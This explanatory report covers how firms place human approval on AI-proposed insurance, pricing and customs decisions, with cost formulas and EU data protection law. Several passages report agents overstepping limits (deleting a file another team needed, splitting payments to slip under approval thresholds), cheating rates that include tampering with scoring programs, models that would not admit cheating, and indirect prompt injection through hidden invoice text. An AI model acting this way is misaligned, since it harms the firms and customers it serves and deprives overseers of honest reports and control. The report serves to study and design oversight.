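# Human approval of AI-assisted business decisions on pricing, insurance, customs and legal matters

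## What does it mean for a person to make the final decision when AI assists?

Human approval of AI-assisted decisions means a person must accept, change or reject what an AI system proposes before the proposal takes effect. Firms use it when AI proposes a price, assesses an insurance claim, classifies goods for customs or drafts a contract. Companies and regulators usually call this keeping a "human in the loop", but they use the phrase for processes that give the person very different amounts of control, including some in which the AI makes the decision.

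A *final decision* is the choice that takes effect on a customer, an authority or the firm's money without further confirmation. A customer can still appeal against a denied claim and a firm can still correct a price, but the denial or price stands until it is changed. The *commit point* is the moment in a workflow when a proposal takes effect, such as when a price goes live, a denial letter goes out or the firm files a declaration. An *approval step* is a stop before the commit point at which a named person must accept, change or reject the AI's proposal. The *approver* is the person with the authority and duty to make that decision.

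### One claim, from filing to payment

The insurer Allianz runs a system in Australia called Project Nemo for claims of up to AUD 500 for food spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* gives the example of an imaginary customer, Laura, who claims AUD 250 after a storm cuts power to her Adelaide home for 20 hours. Seven software agents handle the claim. One plans the workflow, one looks after data security, and the table lists what the other five do.

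| Step | Who or what acts | What happens to Laura's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Laura | She reports the loss online |
| Extracting and checking facts | Coverage agent, weather agent | They compare the loss with her policy and with the weather record |
| Scoring | Fraud agent | It checks for signs of fraud |
| Recommending | Payout agent | It works out an amount |
| Drafting | Audit agent | It writes a summary of the other agents' decisions |
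| Approval step | Claims professional | A person makes the payment decision |
| Commit point | Allianz | The money goes to Laura |

Allianz says that such claims used to take four days or more, and that everything before the human review now takes less than five minutes. The company also states that "payout decisions are never automated". The five minutes do not include the time the reviewer spends on the file.

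Dividing automation into stages helps to show which part of a decision is left to a person. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, cites four stages from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. Nemo automates the first two stages and part of the third, but not the fourth. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish similarly between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A firm that speaks of "AI claims handling" may mean any of these.

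Laura's claim ends in a payment. If the weather agent had found no storm near Adelaide, the recommendation would probably have been a denial, which is an *adverse decision*, meaning one that goes against the person affected. The commit point would then be when the letter is sent. A claim can also have more than one commit point. Suppose a high fraud score puts Laura's file in an investigation queue for three weeks. The score has already affected her by delaying her claim, even though nobody has denied it. If no person confirmed the referral, the machine made the final decision to refer her file.

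### A person in the process who does not decide

Small changes to this workflow can leave the claims professional in place and take the decision away.

Suppose the proposed payment or denial goes out after thirty minutes unless the professional objects. This is level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978, where the computer gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents* applies the scale to current systems. If claims surge after a big storm and the professional never gets to Laura's file, the AI's proposal becomes the decision because the system treats silence as consent. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) frame this as a design question of whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or needs a positive instruction.

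Singapore's regulators favor requiring a positive instruction. The Personal Data Protection Commission's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) reserves the term "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which nothing happens without an affirmative act by a person. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) extends the idea to breakdowns in which the system cannot reach a human supervisor. The system should then refuse the action by default. Refusal has a drawback too, because Laura's claim waits, and a long wait may be little better than a denial for a customer who needs the money.

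Approvers can also lose control of a decision through what the system shows them. In Nemo, the audit agent passes its summary to the claims professional. An approver who reads only the summary has not examined the claim itself. If the weather agent matched Laura's address to the wrong storm, the summary would report a confirmed weather event, and even a careful reader of the summary would not detect the mistake. A firm might reasonably accept that risk for AUD 250 of spoiled food. The system can also limit the approver's options. At level 3 of the Sheridan–Verplank scale, the computer narrows the options to a few. If the screen offers only AUD 180 or AUD 200, the professional chooses between them, but the computer has already ruled out paying the claim in full.

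Wilson and colleagues trace part of the confusion to the loop metaphor. Someone "kept in the loop" by a colleague receives information and is normally not expected to act on it, whereas a control loop in engineering sends instructions back. They call the exploitation of this ambiguity "humanwashing", after greenwashing.

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied a contrasting case in recruitment. When recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, open a vacancy, they see a list of candidates recommended by AI. They can ignore the list and search a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves. Recruiters can therefore find evidence without relying on the AI, and its list has no effect on a candidate until a recruiter acts on it.

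### Four arrangements

Firms place people around the commit point in four usual ways, and often mix them.

Under *approval before action*, every proposal waits for a person's approval, as Nemo's payouts do. Anything the approver cannot see or does not look at goes unchecked, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when their own check would have shown it to be wrong. The arrangement is also slow. The ride-hailing company Grab makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute, as PDPC reports, and concluded that people could not review them and that a poor allocation did little harm. Even where review is possible, too many requests can make people less careful. A commentary in Singapore Law Watch predicts that someone who receives hundreds of requests a day will end up clicking "approve" without thinking.

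Under *escalation of exceptions*, people review only unusual cases. The rest go by straight-through processing, with no human step. A rule picks the exceptions, perhaps those with a large amount, a high fraud score or low confidence. The rule can miss confident mistakes, because a claim that the AI wrongly treats as simple is never escalated, so no person sees it. When Allianz announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic in January 2026, it described agents for motor and health claims, with employees taking over "especially in sensitive or very complex cases". This seems closer to escalation than to Nemo, where a person approves every payout, though Allianz calls both "human-in-the-loop".

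In *spot checks*, a person examines a sample of cases, usually after they have closed. IMDA describes the practice at Dayos, an automation company in Singapore. The company's agent resolves about 60% of internal IT tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section biweekly. Samples show patterns of error well but often miss rare errors. If one case in 1,000 is wrong and the reviewer draws 200 at random, the chance that the sample contains no wrong case is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. The reviewer would need to draw about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of including a wrong one, and would then have to recognise it. Customers outside the sample get no protection unless the firm goes back to look for them.

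*Review after the event* starts from a trigger such as a complaint, an appeal or a financial loss, so it misses cases that nobody reports. Laura will complain about a denial, but she may not notice that she received AUD 210 where her policy allowed AUD 250, and a customer who received too much has no reason to complain. The harm also lasts until the review, so this kind of review suits actions that the firm can undo. Dayos applied this test when it limited audit-only treatment to reversible tickets. Another 30% of tickets need an engineer's sign-off before the agent acts, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. IMDA counts sending communications and making payments among irreversible actions, so both denying and paying Laura's claim would call for prior approval.

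### In, on and over the loop

The familiar labels fit these arrangements only roughly. Approval before action is *in the loop* on nearly any definition. According to Wilson and colleagues, *on the loop* usually means that a person could intervene but does not have to. Escalation fits this label, although an escalated case is in the loop once a person has to decide it. *Over the loop* has two meanings. PDPC treats it as a synonym for "on the loop", a supervisor who can take over when something goes wrong. DPEX Network's *‘Human-in-the-Loop’ Is Not a Magic Wand* uses it for governance of the whole system, as distinct from monitoring its exceptions. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* instead use "human-in-command" alongside "in" and "on". Spot checks and later reviews, which come too late to stop the individual case but may still lead someone to change the system,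 have no settled label.

Some newer schemes name the person's role instead of referring to a "loop". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, lists five roles in order of increasing machine autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Approver is therefore the role with the second-highest level of machine autonomy. IMDA, which draws on the essay for its own four levels, describes the equivalent role as giving approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. So when a vendor says that "a human approves", it may mean that a person approves only the cases the system escalates.

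Shneiderman objects to all such scales of automation because they suggest that more automation must mean less human control. Nemo partly supports his objection, because software does the checking while a person still controls the payment.

### Authority limits and the second signature

Long before AI, firms had to let clerks, branch managers and salespeople act for them without letting any one of them do ruinous damage. One answer was the *authority limit*, the largest amount or risk that a given person or system may commit the firm to alone. A claims handler, for example, might settle claims up to $5,000 and pass anything larger to a supervisor. The commentary in Singapore Law Watch applies this idea to an AI assistant, which may spend $20 on stationery without asking, but not $20,000.

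IMDA adds that people should not give an agent wider permissions than they hold themselves. One of its cases is Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company with a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that limits which employee records the agent may open and caps the amount it may transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Darapaneni and colleagues would call the limit on records access control and the limit on the transfer *action control*, which restricts what an agent may do in a system it is allowed to open, such as how much it may pay.

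Limits per case need some rethinking for AI agents. They worked partly because a human handler can settle only a limited number of claims in a day. An agent with a limit of AUD 500 per claim could overpay a thousand customers by AUD 100 each, costing the firm AUD 100,000 without reaching its limit on any claim. Terminal 3's ceiling addresses this by covering the whole transfer.

The other old control is *second-person sign-off*, also called maker-checker or the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to agree before a decision takes effect. For example, one employee enters a bank transfer and another releases it. The rule guards against fraud as well as error, since a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. If AI enters the transfer and one employee releases it, the routine looks the same from outside, but only one person has agreed. The firm then no longer has this control, even if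 its manual still lists it.

### Scores, drafts and agents

An approver's task also depends on the kind of AI behind the proposal. A *scoring model* gives each case a number, such as a probability of fraud. Someone must then choose a threshold, such as investigating every case above 0.8, and that choice decides thousands of cases at once. The approver of a single case may have much less influence than the person who chose the threshold. But the approver can add knowledge of what the score leaves out, which matters because the score alone doesn't show whether it is wrong.

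With a *language model that drafts*, the approver reviews text. Insurance Journal's *Teach Insurance Teams to Explain AI-Assisted Work to Clients* (2026) opens with a customer who asks whether a policy covers storm damage to a building, and an employee who uses AI to draft a reassuring email. Sending the email is a commit point even though no money moves, because the customer may act on it. A wrong sentence can read as fluently as a correct one, so the approver has to check each statement against the policy. Long drafts may be hard to check once they are finished. In another of IMDA's cases, Bank of Singapore uses AI to draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth, and people review the system's reading of the income documents as well as the final memo.

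An *AI agent* uses software tools to carry out several steps, rather than only answering a question. By the time a payment request reaches the approver, an agent may have already altered a record and emailed a repairer. Early mistakes can cause later ones, as in IMDA's example of an invented stock figure that leads to wrong orders further down a supply chain. The firm therefore has to decide beforehand which actions must wait for approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* stresses that this is a design choice, separate from the agent's ability, so even a very capable agent may have to consult its user before each action. IMDA advises firms to enforce the approval requirement in the surrounding software where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its instructions.

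People who use agents may also be tempted to approve actions in advance. The Chinese technology company Tencent lets its coding agent, CodeBuddy, read files freely but requires a person's approval before it edits them, and that approval expires when the session ends. Approval of a typed system command, however, can be permanent for a project, so the engineer who grants it is deciding about future actions that nobody has seen. Tencent partly addresses this by having CodeBuddy ask for approval again when a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

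## Which decisions should a person approve, and why?

An approval step adds work to every case, but it prevents a loss only when the AI's proposal is wrong and the approver notices. An argument for approval therefore has to show that errors would be expensive and that a person would stop them. The usual arguments vary in how well they establish these two points.

### Losses that nobody can undo

The simplest argument for human approval concerns actions that a firm cannot undo, such as paying a fraudster or sending a confidential file to the wrong company. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a safety test in which an AI agent had to free up storage shared by several software teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

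An approver might not have prevented this, because a request to delete 9,100 megabytes of old files sounds harmless. Only someone who knew that the other team needed the file would have refused. Approval guards against irreversible losses when the approver can see what the firm could lose.

Irreversible harm also seems to be a small part of what goes wrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public user complaints about AI agents. It rates 3.4% of them as irreversible or critical and another 17.1% as hard to recover from. Almost all the rest caused minor damage or none. Nobody verified the complaints, and an AI classifier labelled them. People are also probably more likely to post about severe errors than minor ones, so the share of severe cases among all errors may be even lower. On these figures, irreversibility is a good reason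 to have a person approve a few kinds of action, but not every action.

### One error, thousands of cases

An AI system that misreads a clause may do so for every customer whose policy contains it, whereas a tired claims handler may misread one policy. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a paper on policing, lists the spread of a single flaw to many people at once among the long-standing concerns about automation.

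Case-by-case approval is poorly suited to catching an error that the system repeats across files, such as a misread clause. If the screen never shows the clause, the approver will miss the error in the thousandth file just as in the first. Repeated review helps only if each file gives the approver a fresh chance to spot the error. If that chance is 60% per file, the probability of missing the error ten times running is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, so the firm would find the flaw quickly and could correct every affected case. It is cheaper and safer for someone to approve whatever the cases have in common, such as the reading of the clause, the letter template or the score above which a claim goes to investigators, before the system uses it on anyone.

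### Facts outside the file, and traps inside it

One reason to require a person's approval is that the approver sometimes knows things the AI does not. A sales manager may have heard that a customer is about to switch suppliers, and a local adjuster may know that a street floods every spring. A reviewer in a distant office who sees the same file as the AI doesn't have this extra knowledge, unless they can call someone who does.

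An attacker may also try to mislead the AI by putting instructions in an email, web page or file that it will read. This is called *indirect prompt injection*. For example, a repair invoice might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to rate the claim as low risk. Faisal reports that such attacks succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, though this figure apparently counts an attack as successful if any of 15 attempts worked. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant.

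Persistence helps an attacker even against stronger models. Faisal's figures come from the security company Gray Swan, which also runs public contests where people try to make AI models misbehave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded in a November 2026 contest. If each of a fraudster's attempts independently had that chance of success, 25 attempts would give roughly even odds of at least one success. This is only a rough guide because the contest did not use insurance claims.

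Invisible text in an invoice cannot manipulate a human approver, although a well-forged invoice may fool both a person and an AI. This protection works only if the approver opens the invoice itself, because the attacker may have already misled the AI that summarises it.

### How often agents cut corners

Even without an attacker, an agent may reach its goal in a way its user would have forbidden. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and each model attempts every variant five times.

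| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These percentages leave out honest mistakes, so they are not error rates for business decisions. An agent may also be more or less likely to misbehave when handling a firm's claims or tariff codes than in the test scenarios. The estimates are imprecise too, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the rates differ so much between models that the choice of model must affect how much checking a firm needs. A company that moves its agent to a cheaper model could lose the savings to extra review.

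It is less clear whether cheating on small tasks predicts cheating on important ones. Cawley (2026) gives that warning in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Faisal cites some support for it from Anthropic's research on models that learned to cheat during training and later misbehaved more seriously.

A firm also cannot rely on asking the agent whether it cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it. The online catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, inside or outside such tests, in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and took steps to conceal something. An approver therefore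 needs evidence independent of the agent's own account.

### Someone to answer for the decision

The last argument for approval is that customers, courts and regulators should be able to find a person who is responsible for a decision and can explain it. People often mention *Moffatt v. Air Canada* first in support of this argument, but the case supports a slightly different point.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline did not consider requests after travel, according to a page linked in the same reply. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction, but did not get it. An Air Canada representative later admitted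 that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers need not check one part of a site against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

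The decision has limited authority. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and Barry Sookman's commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls it an incremental step from earlier law, which dealt with automated tools that followed a fixed program. Still, its reasoning is hard to fault, because a firm that has a machine answer its customers has chosen to communicate with them that way.

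Air Canada was liable for its chatbot's wrong answer on bereavement fares although no employee had approved it. A firm therefore does not need a human approver to be answerable for such errors, but the case gives it a financial reason to prevent them. Approving every message in a live chat would be impractical, but an employee could have checked the chatbot's answer against the airline's policy before customers saw it. Speaking to an employee did not correct the error for the customer, Moffatt, who telephoned an Air Canada representative on the day of the first booking and learned the approximate bereavement fare. There was no evidence that they discussed claiming it afterwards.

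Firms may also find it harder to pass the cost of AI errors to an insurer. Michelle Worrall of the cyber insurance firm Resilience says in Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026) that many insurers have "tapped their brakes" since OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. She expects policy terms on AI to keep changing.

A named approver can still be useful inside the firm, because someone has to know why a claim failed when the customer calls. Relins and Birks doubt that this holds for general-purpose AI, meaning systems built on language models that will attempt almost any task. When the AI has done the analysis and written a fluent justification, the person who signs may have little basis for an independent view. In that case, the signature shows who can be blamed, but not that anyone judged the decision.

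### The case against approval

On some hard judgements, the AI is now much better than the professional who would check it, so in those cases the approver may not be the safeguard described in the arguments so far.

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its medical system MAI-DxO. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system starts without a complete file. It decides what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests, and revises its hypotheses as results arrive. This weakens the argument that a person should approve decisions because the AI may lack facts, since an AI that can ask questions can fill some of the gaps itself.

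MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The cases were simulations, the physicians worked alone, and the study did not measure whether patients recovered. Even so, the gaps are large, and nobody should assume that a claims adjuster or customs clerk is better placed than the doctors were.

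The study compared doctors with the AI but did not test doctors checking the AI's diagnoses. Checking is a different job, since a person may recognise a bad answer without being able to produce a good one. MAI-DxO was wrong in 17% of the hard cases. If a doctor corrected a fifth of those errors but also replaced a tenth of the right diagnoses with wrong ones, accuracy would fall from 83% to about 78%. The corrections would add 3.4 percentage points, but the mistakes would remove 8.3. To improve the result, the doctor would have to be about five times as likely to overturn a wrong diagnosis as a right one. This ratio rises as the AI improves, and would be 49 for an AI that erred in only 2% of cases.

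Requiring approval also delays decisions, and much of the harm falls on customers. Suppose 10,000 insurance claims each wait two days for an approver. If 2% of the AI's proposals are wrong and the approver catches 60% of those, the approver stops 120 errors, while the 9,800 customers whose proposals were correct wait a combined 19,600 days. The delay may be worthwhile if each error would have cost someone $20,000, but it is clearly not worthwhile for small claims, such as those for spoiled food.

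Frequent approvals can also make approvers less careful. Like Singapore Law Watch, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, warns that approvers may click without thinking, though it gives no measurements. If they are right, an approver who has clicked through 300 small refunds will give less attention to the large payment that follows.

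### A rule for a single decision

Both sides are arguing about quantities that a firm can try to estimate. The table gives each quantity a symbol and its value for a hypothetical $20,000 payment.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the AI's proposal is wrong | 2% |
| L | Loss if a wrong proposal takes effect | $20,000 |
| d | Catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that the approver stops | 0.6 |
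| f | Chance that the approver overturns a correct proposal | 1% |
| M | Cost of overturning a correct proposal | $2,000 |
| c | Cost of review and delay per case | $40 |

Without an approval step, the firm loses p·L per case on average. With one, it still loses p·(1 − d)·L through the errors that the approver misses. It also pays c for each review, and (1 − p)·f·M for the correct proposals that the approver spoils. Approval pays when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

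**p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M**

The left side is the loss that approval prevents. For the $20,000 payment it comes to 0.02 × 0.6 × $20,000, or $240. The right side is $40 + 0.98 × 0.01 × $2,000, or $59.60. The firm gains about $180 per case by having a person approve. If the other values stay the same, approval breaks even when L is $59.60 ÷ 0.012, or about $4,970.

For a $60 refund, approval prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × $60, or 72 cents, but the review alone costs $40. Even if the approver caught every error, the AI would have to be wrong at least two times in three for approval to recover that cost.

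The $20,000 result is sturdier against some changes than others:

| Change to the example | Loss prevented | Cost of approval | Does approval pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $240 | $59.60 | Yes |
| Catch rate falls to 0.1 | $40 | $59.60 | No |
| AI's error rate falls to 0.4% | $48 | $59.92 | No |
| Overturning a correct proposal costs $20,000 | $240 | $236 | Barely |

The last row deserves attention because firms easily forget M. If a payment would have saved a customer's business, wrongly refusing it may be as harmful as wrongly making it. In the original example, the approver overturns 120 wrong proposals and 98 correct ones out of 10,000, so nearly half of the interventions are mistakes. The approval step is still worthwhile because each error caught saves ten times what each mistaken intervention costs.

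The catch rate of 0.6 is an assumption, and a firm has to measure its own. The AI's error rate may be harder to measure. A firm can test a system that assigns scores or categories by comparing its outputs with known answers. But Relins and Birks point out that free text has no settled standard of correctness, and that a draft can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. They also argue that a firm can learn little about one setting from results in another.

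This is a serious objection to exact calculations, but many decisions do not need them. Having a person approve the $20,000 payment is worth the cost whenever the AI is wrong more than about 0.5% of the time, so a firm that believes the error rate is between 1% and 5% can require approval without a more precise estimate. No realistic error rate would justify a $40 review of the refund. The uncertainty matters for decisions that fall between these two cases.

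### Where the rule misleads

The formula's result depends on which losses a firm includes, and other people's losses are the easiest to leave out. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies a valid $5,000 claim, and one customer in ten challenges such a denial successfully, at an extra cost to the insurer of $1,000. On average the insurer gains $4,400. If it counts only its own losses, L is negative and checking denials is never worth the cost. L therefore has to include customers' losses, even those that never reach the firm. Moffatt's loss reached Air Canada only because Moffatt kept the screenshot, turned down a $200 coupon and brought a claim over $880, when many people would have given up. Some laws make the calculation unnecessary by requiring a person to make any denial.

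Small errors also add up. If a retailer makes 50,000 refunds of $60 a year and 2% are wrong, it loses $60,000. Reviewing each refund would cost $2 million, so applying the formula correctly rules this out. But the firm should also apply the formula to changes in its refund policy, because a policy change affects all the refunds. Suppose a change has a 2% chance of overpaying every customer by $10. The possible loss is $500,000, and an approver with a catch rate of 0.6 prevents an average loss of $6,000, which would pay for several days of careful checking.

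An agent, a supplier or an employee might also divide the $20,000 payment into five of $4,000, each below the break-even point of $4,970. Fraud is the obvious motive, but an agent might split payments without intending fraud. If it is trying to finish a task and has to wait whenever a payment exceeds a limit, it could find that smaller payments go through. This would be close to the boundary-crossing that Gray Swan counts as cheating. The firm can guard against splitting by adding up payments to the same recipient, or for the same event, over a period and comparing the total with the limit.

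Many AI systems attach to each proposal an estimate of how likely it is to be right, but this confidence score can be a poor basis for setting p. If a firm relies on a score of 99.8% for the $20,000 payment, it sets p at 0.2%, calculates that approval would prevent only $24 of expected loss, and sends the payment unchecked. If 2% of proposals with that score are in fact wrong, approval would have prevented $240 of expected loss. Scores are most misleading where approval would help most, because an AI that lacks a crucial fact or has followed a hidden instruction may still report high confidence. AWS advises against letting a language model that reads untrusted content decide which requests are risky, since the content could cause it to choose "low risk". Fixed rules in ordinary software should decide, and a model's assessment may at most be an extra input that those rules check.

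The formula also ignores the risk of ruin because it uses average losses. It treats a sure loss of $10,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million as equal. A large insurer can do the same, but a small importer that would go bankrupt from losing $1 million should require approval at average losses well below the formula's threshold.

### Sorting the cases

Approvers' managers won't solve an inequality for every refund, so firms sort decisions with simpler rules, each of which replaces part of the calculation.

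A firm that sorts **by amount** can use the break-even value as its limit. With the costs in the example, it would send payments above about $5,000 to an approver. The limit should change with the inputs. If a new model halves the error rate to 1%, the limit roughly doubles to $9,970. As a baseline, AWS sorts **by type of action**. Agents may read data freely, low-risk changes to records need one reviewer, and financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. These rules are easy to enforce, but they require stricter approval for the $60 refund than the cost rule justifies.

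**Reversibility** changes L. Suppose a firm has a 90% chance of noticing a wrong $20,000 payment to a regular supplier and recovering it, at a cost of $500. The expected loss from an error is then 0.9 × $500 + 0.1 × $20,000, or $2,450, and the payment can go ahead without approval. If the $20,000 is going to a new account abroad and the chance of recovery is only 10%, the expected loss is $18,050, and a person should approve the payment. An action counts as reversible only if somebody is likely to notice the error in time, so a firm that relies on this test also needs later checks.

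**Novelty** matters because a firm has no good estimate of p for a new type of case, such as one involving a new product, customer or kind of document. AWS also lists an unusual time of day, location or frequency of requests as signs of novelty. A change of AI model should count too. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%, but another update could raise the rate. A cautious firm starts by requiring a person's approval for every case and relaxes this as evidence accumulates. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%, it would need to check about 600 cases in a row without finding an error, if its checkers missed nothing. If they caught only 60% of errors, it would need about 1,000.

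Once a kind of case is familiar, the firm may let an approver authorise matching cases in advance. AWS accepts such standing approvals for routine work if each covers a specific command, set of values or resource, and if the firm can audit and revoke it. For high-risk operations, AWS would either exclude standing approvals or require someone to reconfirm them regularly. It rejects blanket approval of a whole type of action.

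Finally, many firms sort **by the direction of the outcome**. The AI may grant a claim or a discount, but a person must confirm an adverse decision. This partly corrects for losses that a firm's accounts leave out, because the customer bears most of the harm from a wrongful denial but none from a wrongful payment. It also spares most customers the delay of a review. However, automatic approval attracts fraud, because anyone who learns of the rule knows that a doctored invoice only has to lead the AI to a favourable decision. These approvals therefore need an amount limit and spot checks.

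"Favourable" can also be hard to define. A low customs duty pleases the importer at first, but the authority may later demand the difference and a penalty. The chatbot promised Moffatt a refund, so a rule that checked only refusals would have let its message through. For messages like that, the firm has to consider what it is committing itself to, as well as whether the customer will be pleased.

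## When does the law count a decision as made by a person?

Under European data protection law, whether a person made a decision depends on whether they had any real influence on the outcome, so their name on it does not settle the question. The EU's AI Act regulates how people supervise certain AI systems, regardless of who makes the individual decisions. Some newer American state laws give customers rights whenever AI strongly influenced a decision, even if an employee signed it.

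One case shows the differences. At a life insurer, an AI system scores each application, and the score sets the premium or leads to a refusal. An employee confirms 400 scores a day, which allows 72 seconds per application in an eight-hour day without breaks, and has never changed one. The longer this record lasts, the harder it is to attribute to the AI's accuracy. In a year of 220 working days, the employee confirms 88,000 scores. If only one score in 10,000 were wrong and the employee caught 60% of those errors, the chance of a year without a change would be about 0.5%.

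### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, the firm must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, need explicit consent or a basis in law that serves a substantial public interest.

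Article 22 protects only people, so it does not cover many business decisions, such as the tariff code on a company's shipment or a contract between two firms. An ordinary shop price rarely affects anyone significantly, but under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a personalised price could do so if it effectively prevented someone from buying. A refusal of life insurance is much more likely to qualify as a significant effect.

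Under the same guidelines, revised in 2018, a firm cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The life insurer's employee can hardly read a medical history in 72 seconds, so the decisions probably count as automated.

The decisions can still be lawful. The insurer could ask applicants for explicit consent, which it would probably need anyway because the system uses health data, and give them a way to reach a person who will reconsider. If 2% of applicants contested their result, the employee would have eight cases a day and an hour for each. This might protect applicants better than having the employee confirm 400 decisions a day. Consent is the weak point because it must be freely given, and an applicant may have no real choice if every insurer uses similar software.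 A Commission proposal of November 2025 would make the contract exception easier to use by allowing it even where a person could have made the same decision.

### When the score is already the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU decided *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a case about a German credit agency. SCHUFA sells lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay, and leaves the decision to the lender. An applicant who had been refused by a lender asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. The agency gave general information, withheld the rest as a trade secret, and said that the lender had made the decision.

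The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a calculation it had not made, and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

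If the life insurer buys its scores from a vendor, the vendor may therefore be making automated decisions about the applicants, in which case it needs its own legal basis under Article 22. The ruling sets no percentage for "strongly". The case is easy when an employee has followed every score, but less certain when a firm's staff depart from one score in ten. Agreement alone doesn't settle the question either, because an underwriter may examine a file independently and reach the same result as the AI. A firm that wants to rely on such an examination needs some record of it.

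A person who receives an automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The customer is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but showing how far different personal data would have changed the result may be. A firm that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

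For the life insurer, a useful answer might be that the applicant would have paid the standard premium if their blood pressure reading had been lower. The employee who confirms scores probably can't give that answer, so the insurer has to get it from the system or its vendor.

### The British test of "meaningful human involvement"

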